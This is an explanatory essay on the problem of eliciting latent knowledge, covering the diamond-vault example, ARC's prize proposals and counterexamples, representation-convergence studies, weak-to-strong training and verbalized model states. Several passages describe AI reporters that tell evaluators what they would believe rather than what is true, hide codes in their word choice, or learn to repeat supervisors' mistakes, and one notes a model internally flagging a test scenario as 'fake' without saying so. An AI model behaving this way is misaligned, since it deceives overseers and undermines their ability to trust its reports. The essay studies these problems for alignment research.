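The main example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is a vault with a diamond in it. A program protects the diamond by operating doors, traps and robot arms, often in sequences too complicated for a person to follow. A predictor predicts what the vault's camera will show for a proposed sequence of actions, and the program picks a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to people. But the footage can look good even if the diamond is gone, because a thief might have put a screen in front of the camera that shows the room with the diamond still in place.

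To predict this footage, the predictor probably has to compute that the screen will go up, so its internal numbers should contain some trace of the theft. People therefore add a reporter, a component that receives those numbers and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer.

This training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator uses the predictor's internal numbers to work out what is happening in the vault and describes it in human terms. A human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that.

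| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond behind a screen | Diamond | No | Yes |

Someone who has only the footage can label the first two cases correctly but not the third. Both reporters label the first two correctly, and three million more cases like those would not distinguish the reporters.

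The owners could stage some thefts behind a screen and add these to the training data with the right labels. That would rule out a reporter that simulates the person watching, but not one that simulates the people who staged the thefts. Such a reporter would still be wrong about any trick those people had not thought of.

Giving people more data does not always help. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that sends a person all its laser measurements of its surroundings. The person receives the same numbers as the drone's software but can't tell from them what shapes the objects have.

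### How finer structure makes the problem harder

*ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. If one of the predictor's internal numbers stood for "diamond on the pedestal", a translator would only have to look up that number. But the predictor might keep track of atoms, or sort situations into categories that match no human ones. Researchers call this difference in concepts an ontology mismatch.

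The further the predictor's description is from ours, the more complicated a translator has to be. A human simulator only needs a model of what people believe, which doesn't become more complicated when the predictor does. Since neural networks tend to learn simple solutions first, training is more likely to produce the simulator when the predictor makes finer or stranger distinctions.

Even a reporter that translates perfectly can leave out finer structure, because it answers only the question people ask. Suppose every patient in the invented group counts as "high risk" under the doctors' rule, and the doctors ask the reporter whether each one is high risk by that rule. The truthful answer is always yes, so the doctors never learn that half the patients are in much more danger than the rest.

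Asking for a probability would solve that problem, but doctors would also want to know why one patient's risk is higher. There may be no word for the reason, as there may be none for what the knee-pain network was responding to. Without a reason, doctors would find it harder to tell a sign of disease from a shortcut such as the hospital ward.

### Proposed remedies and their counterexamples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for solutions in early 2022. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. For each type of proposal, ARC looked for a conceivable situation in which a bad reporter would score at least as well as the translator. One such situation was enough to defeat a proposal, because ARC wanted a method that would work however the predictor turned out.

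Several proposals use the first and last rows of the table above. The footage is the same in both, so a human simulator gives the same answers, while a translator's answers differ. Training could therefore reward a reporter whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. But a simulator can also earn this reward by using the internal numbers as a source of randomness to choose among the situations that fit the footage, so its answers vary without reflecting what happened.

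Other proposals reward a reporter for answers that help a second AI system with a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal numbers. Random answers chosen in a simple way might not help, but a reporter could help the second system by hiding a code in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people can't settle. Restricting the wording and requiring the answers to be consistent with each other would make such a code harder to hide. ARC accepts that a code could then be too hard to compute, and treats its counterexample as an extra pessimistic assumption.

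One proposal is to penalise a model during training if its answers change suddenly when little else has changed. Suppose a thief raises the screen in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until it goes up between two frames of the video. A human simulator reports that the diamond has gone in every attempt except the last, although the last two attempts are almost identical. However, the predictor may store its description as something like sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence changes very little of it but reverses its meaning, so a translator's answers would jump too.

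| Remedy | Why it might work | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer the simplest reporter | Simulating a person sounds complicated | Translating a very unfamiliar description may be more complicated |
| Train on the judgements of people with AI assistants | They make fewer mistakes | The reporter may simulate the assisted people and be wrong where they are |
| Limit how many of the predictor's internal numbers the reporter can use | A simulator needs to know what the camera shows | It may take fewer numbers to work out what people will believe than what is true |
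| Train a series of reporters for gradually more capable predictors | Each needs only a small change to the last one | A predictor may develop a new way of describing the world, and the reporter may simulate people for that part |
| Train several reporters and keep those that agree | Different errors should cancel out | Human simulators agree with each other |
| Train in simulated worlds where the truth is known | People can label every case | Translating well in a simulation may not carry over to the real world |

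Consistency checks would probably not expose a human simulator either, because an observer's mistaken picture of the vault can be perfectly coherent.

These counterexamples show that none of the methods is guaranteed to work. Some of the counterexamples require an unlucky combination of circumstances, so we can't infer from them how often a real reporter would fail.

Friedl and colleagues prove a more general result. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the value the system itself considers most probable,

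honest answer = the y with the highest P_A(Y = y | inputs)

where Y is the fact in question and P_A is the probability according to the system's own model. An honest system with a poor model can therefore give false answers.

Suppose the human evaluators make no mistakes during training but would make one in some other situation. A system that always gives the answer they would judge correct earns the same perfect score as an honest one. A training method that selects only on behaviour, and doesn't otherwise favour one of two systems that score equally well, may produce either. If the feedback does contain mistakes, and the system can learn to predict them, honest answers lose marks and only a system that predicts the evaluators' judgements, mistakes included, gets the best possible score.

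The theorem does not give the probability of ending up with a simulator, and it does not rule out methods that look inside a model or otherwise favour honest systems. It also assumes that people and the system describe the world with the same variables, so it does not cover ontology mismatch. Friedl and colleagues ask what would count as an honest answer when a question refers to something with no counterpart in the system's model.

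### Whether different systems learn the same concepts

Translation would be much easier if all good predictors ended up with roughly the concepts people use. The researcher John Wentworth proposed that they do, an idea he called the natural abstraction hypothesis. On this view, the world itself makes some summaries more useful than others, so very different learners should discover the same ones.

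*Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which one agent's concept is sure to be translatable into another's. In the simplest case, there are two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a concept Λ that satisfies

1. X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known
2. Λ can be worked out from X₁ alone, or from X₂ alone

Suppose a factory makes coins that land heads either 30 or 70 per cent of the time. Let X₁ be a coin's first thousand flips and X₂ its next thousand. The type of coin very nearly satisfies both conditions. Once we know the type, the first thousand flips don't help us predict the next thousand, and either set of flips is enough to identify the type. Anyone who wants to predict one set from the other will need this concept, whatever they call it. The exact order of the first thousand flips fails the second condition, because nobody can work it out from the next thousand.

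Coarse concepts that show up in many parts of the data are therefore more likely to meet the conditions. A fine detail that shows up in only one part fails the second condition, so the theorem does not guarantee that people have a concept for it. Even when the conditions hold, the agents still have to learn which words refer to which concepts.

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks' internal descriptions become more alike as the networks become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text, because they are approaching the same statistical model of reality. One of their tests used 1,024 images with captions. For each image, they found the ten others that a vision model placed closest to it. They did the same for its caption with a language model, then counted how many neighbours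 the two lists shared. Unrelated models would share about 1 per cent of their neighbours by chance. More capable language models shared more neighbours with vision models.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some of the evidence for convergence is an artefact of model size. Measures that compare the whole arrangement of items, rather than just each item's neighbours, give higher scores by chance when a model describes each item with more numbers. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so models with more layers are more likely to produce a high match by chance.

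To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, recalculated the score many times, and found the threshold that only 5 per cent of shuffles exceed. The corrected score is

(score − threshold) / (maximum score − threshold)

or zero if the score is below the threshold. A raw score of 0.4 with a threshold of 0.3 and a maximum of 1 becomes about 0.14. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, and checked how strongly each measure of similarity was correlated with the language model's ability.

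| Measure of similarity | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Whole arrangement (linear CKA) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Whole arrangement (Procrustes distance) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

They conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart items are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that this contrast is harder to interpret because the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. However, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting the best match over many layers can itself remove a trend, so models may still be converging on the whole arrangement.

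Agreement on neighbours is also a fairly coarse test with only 1,024 items. The closest match to a photograph of a particular beach might be the only other beach in the set. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the comparison with up to 15 million images. In some of its examples, the vision model and the language model had the same nearest neighbour in the small set. In the larger set, each model had a closer neighbour, but the two neighbours were different. The models may therefore agree less about fine distinctions than about broad ones.

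Some of the similarity between models does not come from learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained ones, with random settings, were more alike than trained ones. The trained models were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar representations don't establish a single underlying reality, since models may only share a statistical model of whatever produces their data. Two models that agree with each other may still both differ from people.

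### Human and non-human concepts

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) asks whether networks learn our concepts. He counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. On his account, part of a network represents a concept if it becomes active when the network receives an instance of the concept, and if removing or altering that part changes the concept's role in the network's predictions.

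Freiesleben concludes from existing research that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones. He cites transfer learning, in which a network trained for one task is useful for another, as evidence for human concepts, and adversarial examples as evidence against them. He finds only weak evidence that networks store a concept in a single unit, so a translator would usually have to combine many internal numbers.

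By his definition, the set of human concepts keeps changing. Nobody had the concept of a smartphone a hundred years ago, and the smooth slope in lead aVL of an ECG became a human concept when Obermeyer and colleagues described it. AlphaZero's concepts are harder to classify, because grandmasters seemed to learn something from the examples but nobody could say exactly what.

Researchers can also move a network's concepts closer to ours. Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues did this for vision models in a 2025 *Nature* study. People organise what they see on several levels, from a breed of dog to animals in general, and the researchers found that vision models did not capture all these levels accurately. They trained a teacher model to imitate people's choices of the odd one out of three images, then used it to adjust the internal descriptions of other vision models.

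The adjusted models matched human judgements of similarity better, including how uncertain people were. They also did better on a range of other tasks and on images unlike their training data. Human categories therefore improved these networks, which is a problem for anyone who thinks that learned predictors succeed by escaping such categories. (Language models have a different mismatch: they reproduce human categories fairly well but miss people's judgements of what is typical.)

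This repair works where people can judge the images. When radiologists see no difference between two knees, their similarity judgements can't teach a network to describe one. Training on those judgements might weaken a distinction that predicts pain, so anyone who tried it on medical images would need to check that the network still predicted outcomes as well as before.

### Training strong models on weak labels

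Another approach is to train a model on imperfect human answers and hope that it gives better ones. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by analogy. They had no superhuman model to supervise, so they used a small language model as the supervisor of a larger one. The small model labelled the training examples, sometimes wrongly, and the large model learned from those labels. The researchers measured

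gap recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's) / (ceiling − supervisor's)

where the ceiling is the large model's accuracy after training on correct labels. The formula has the same form as completeness. If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 75 and the ceiling is 90, the student has recovered half of the gap.

The students usually did better than their supervisors. When a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 reached nearly the level of GPT-3.5. To get this result, the researchers added a training term that reinforced the student's confident answers even when they differed from the supervisor's. The method worked much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, where ordinary training on weak labels recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

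These models are now several generations old. In 2024, Peter Hase and colleagues tested a related method. They trained language models on easy questions with correct answers and found that these models often did as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. Both results suggest that a model can use its existing knowledge instead of just imitating whoever supplied its labels.

But Friedl and colleagues' theorem suggests that this may become less likely as models improve. A student that can predict its supervisor's mistakes gets a better training score by repeating them. GPT-4 may have been poor at predicting GPT-2's mistakes, while a future model could be very good at predicting ours. Burns and colleagues raised this concern themselves. They also noted that GPT-4 had learned from text in which people had solved similar tasks, and no such text would exist for knowledge that no person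 has.

Both experiments need correct answers to measure success. In a domain without them, nobody could calculate the ceiling or tell whether a student that disagreed with its supervisor was right.

### What a language model can put into words

A reporter might not need separate training if the model can already put the relevant part of its internal state into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) examines how much of its internal state a model can put into words, mainly in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

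At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers calculated how a small change in these numbers affects the final layer, from which the model produces words. They averaged the effect over a thousand prompts and over later positions in the text:

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

This average gives a direction in the model's internal numbers for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Shifting the numbers along that direction makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. The researchers can therefore list the words that an internal state tends to lead to, even if the model never writes them. When they asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting, "nine" and then "seven" appeared on the list in successive layers.

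Usually no more than about 25 words were meaningfully active at once, and together they accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's internal numbers. To test whether this small part affects what the model reports, the researchers asked it to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced the internal representation of its choice with that of another item, for example swapping soccer for rugby.

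They did this in three ways. The first used only the directions for the two words. For the other two, they asked the model to "Tell me about" each concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts to get a fuller representation of it. They then split that representation into a part made of word directions, which typically accounted for 6 to 7 per cent of its variation, and the remainder.

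| What the researchers swapped | New item reached the model's five most likely answers |
|---|---|
| The directions for the two words | 88% |
| The part of the concept made of word directions | 59% |
| The rest of the concept | 5% |

When they also stopped the new concept from re-entering the word directions in later layers, the 5 per cent fell to zero. So the model's report depended almost entirely on a small part of its representation.

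Much of the other 90 per cent may be information that people have words for but that the model is not about to mention, so we can't conclude that it consists of non-human concepts. In one test, the model correctly continued a story in the past tense, but "past" was not among the active words. When the researchers instead asked when the events took place, "past" appeared among them while the model was reading the same passage. A suitable question can evidently move some information into a form the model can report.

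The method detects only words and word fragments in the vocabulary, so it cannot find a distinction that has no word. In one example, it showed that the model had identified a protein's function from its raw sequence, but it cannot show which unnamed features of the sequence led to that answer.

An active word can also be false. Gurnee and colleagues knew which concept they had swapped in, so they could check the model's report against it. Nobody would have that information about a real vault, and a model simulating a human observer would presumably have the observer's mistaken answer among its active words. The method is more useful when the active words conflict with the model's answer. In some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" were active although the model's output did not mention that the scenario might be a test. If "screen" or "stolen" were active while a model reported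 that the diamond was safe, the owners would have good reason to inspect the vault, but the absence of those words would give little reassurance.
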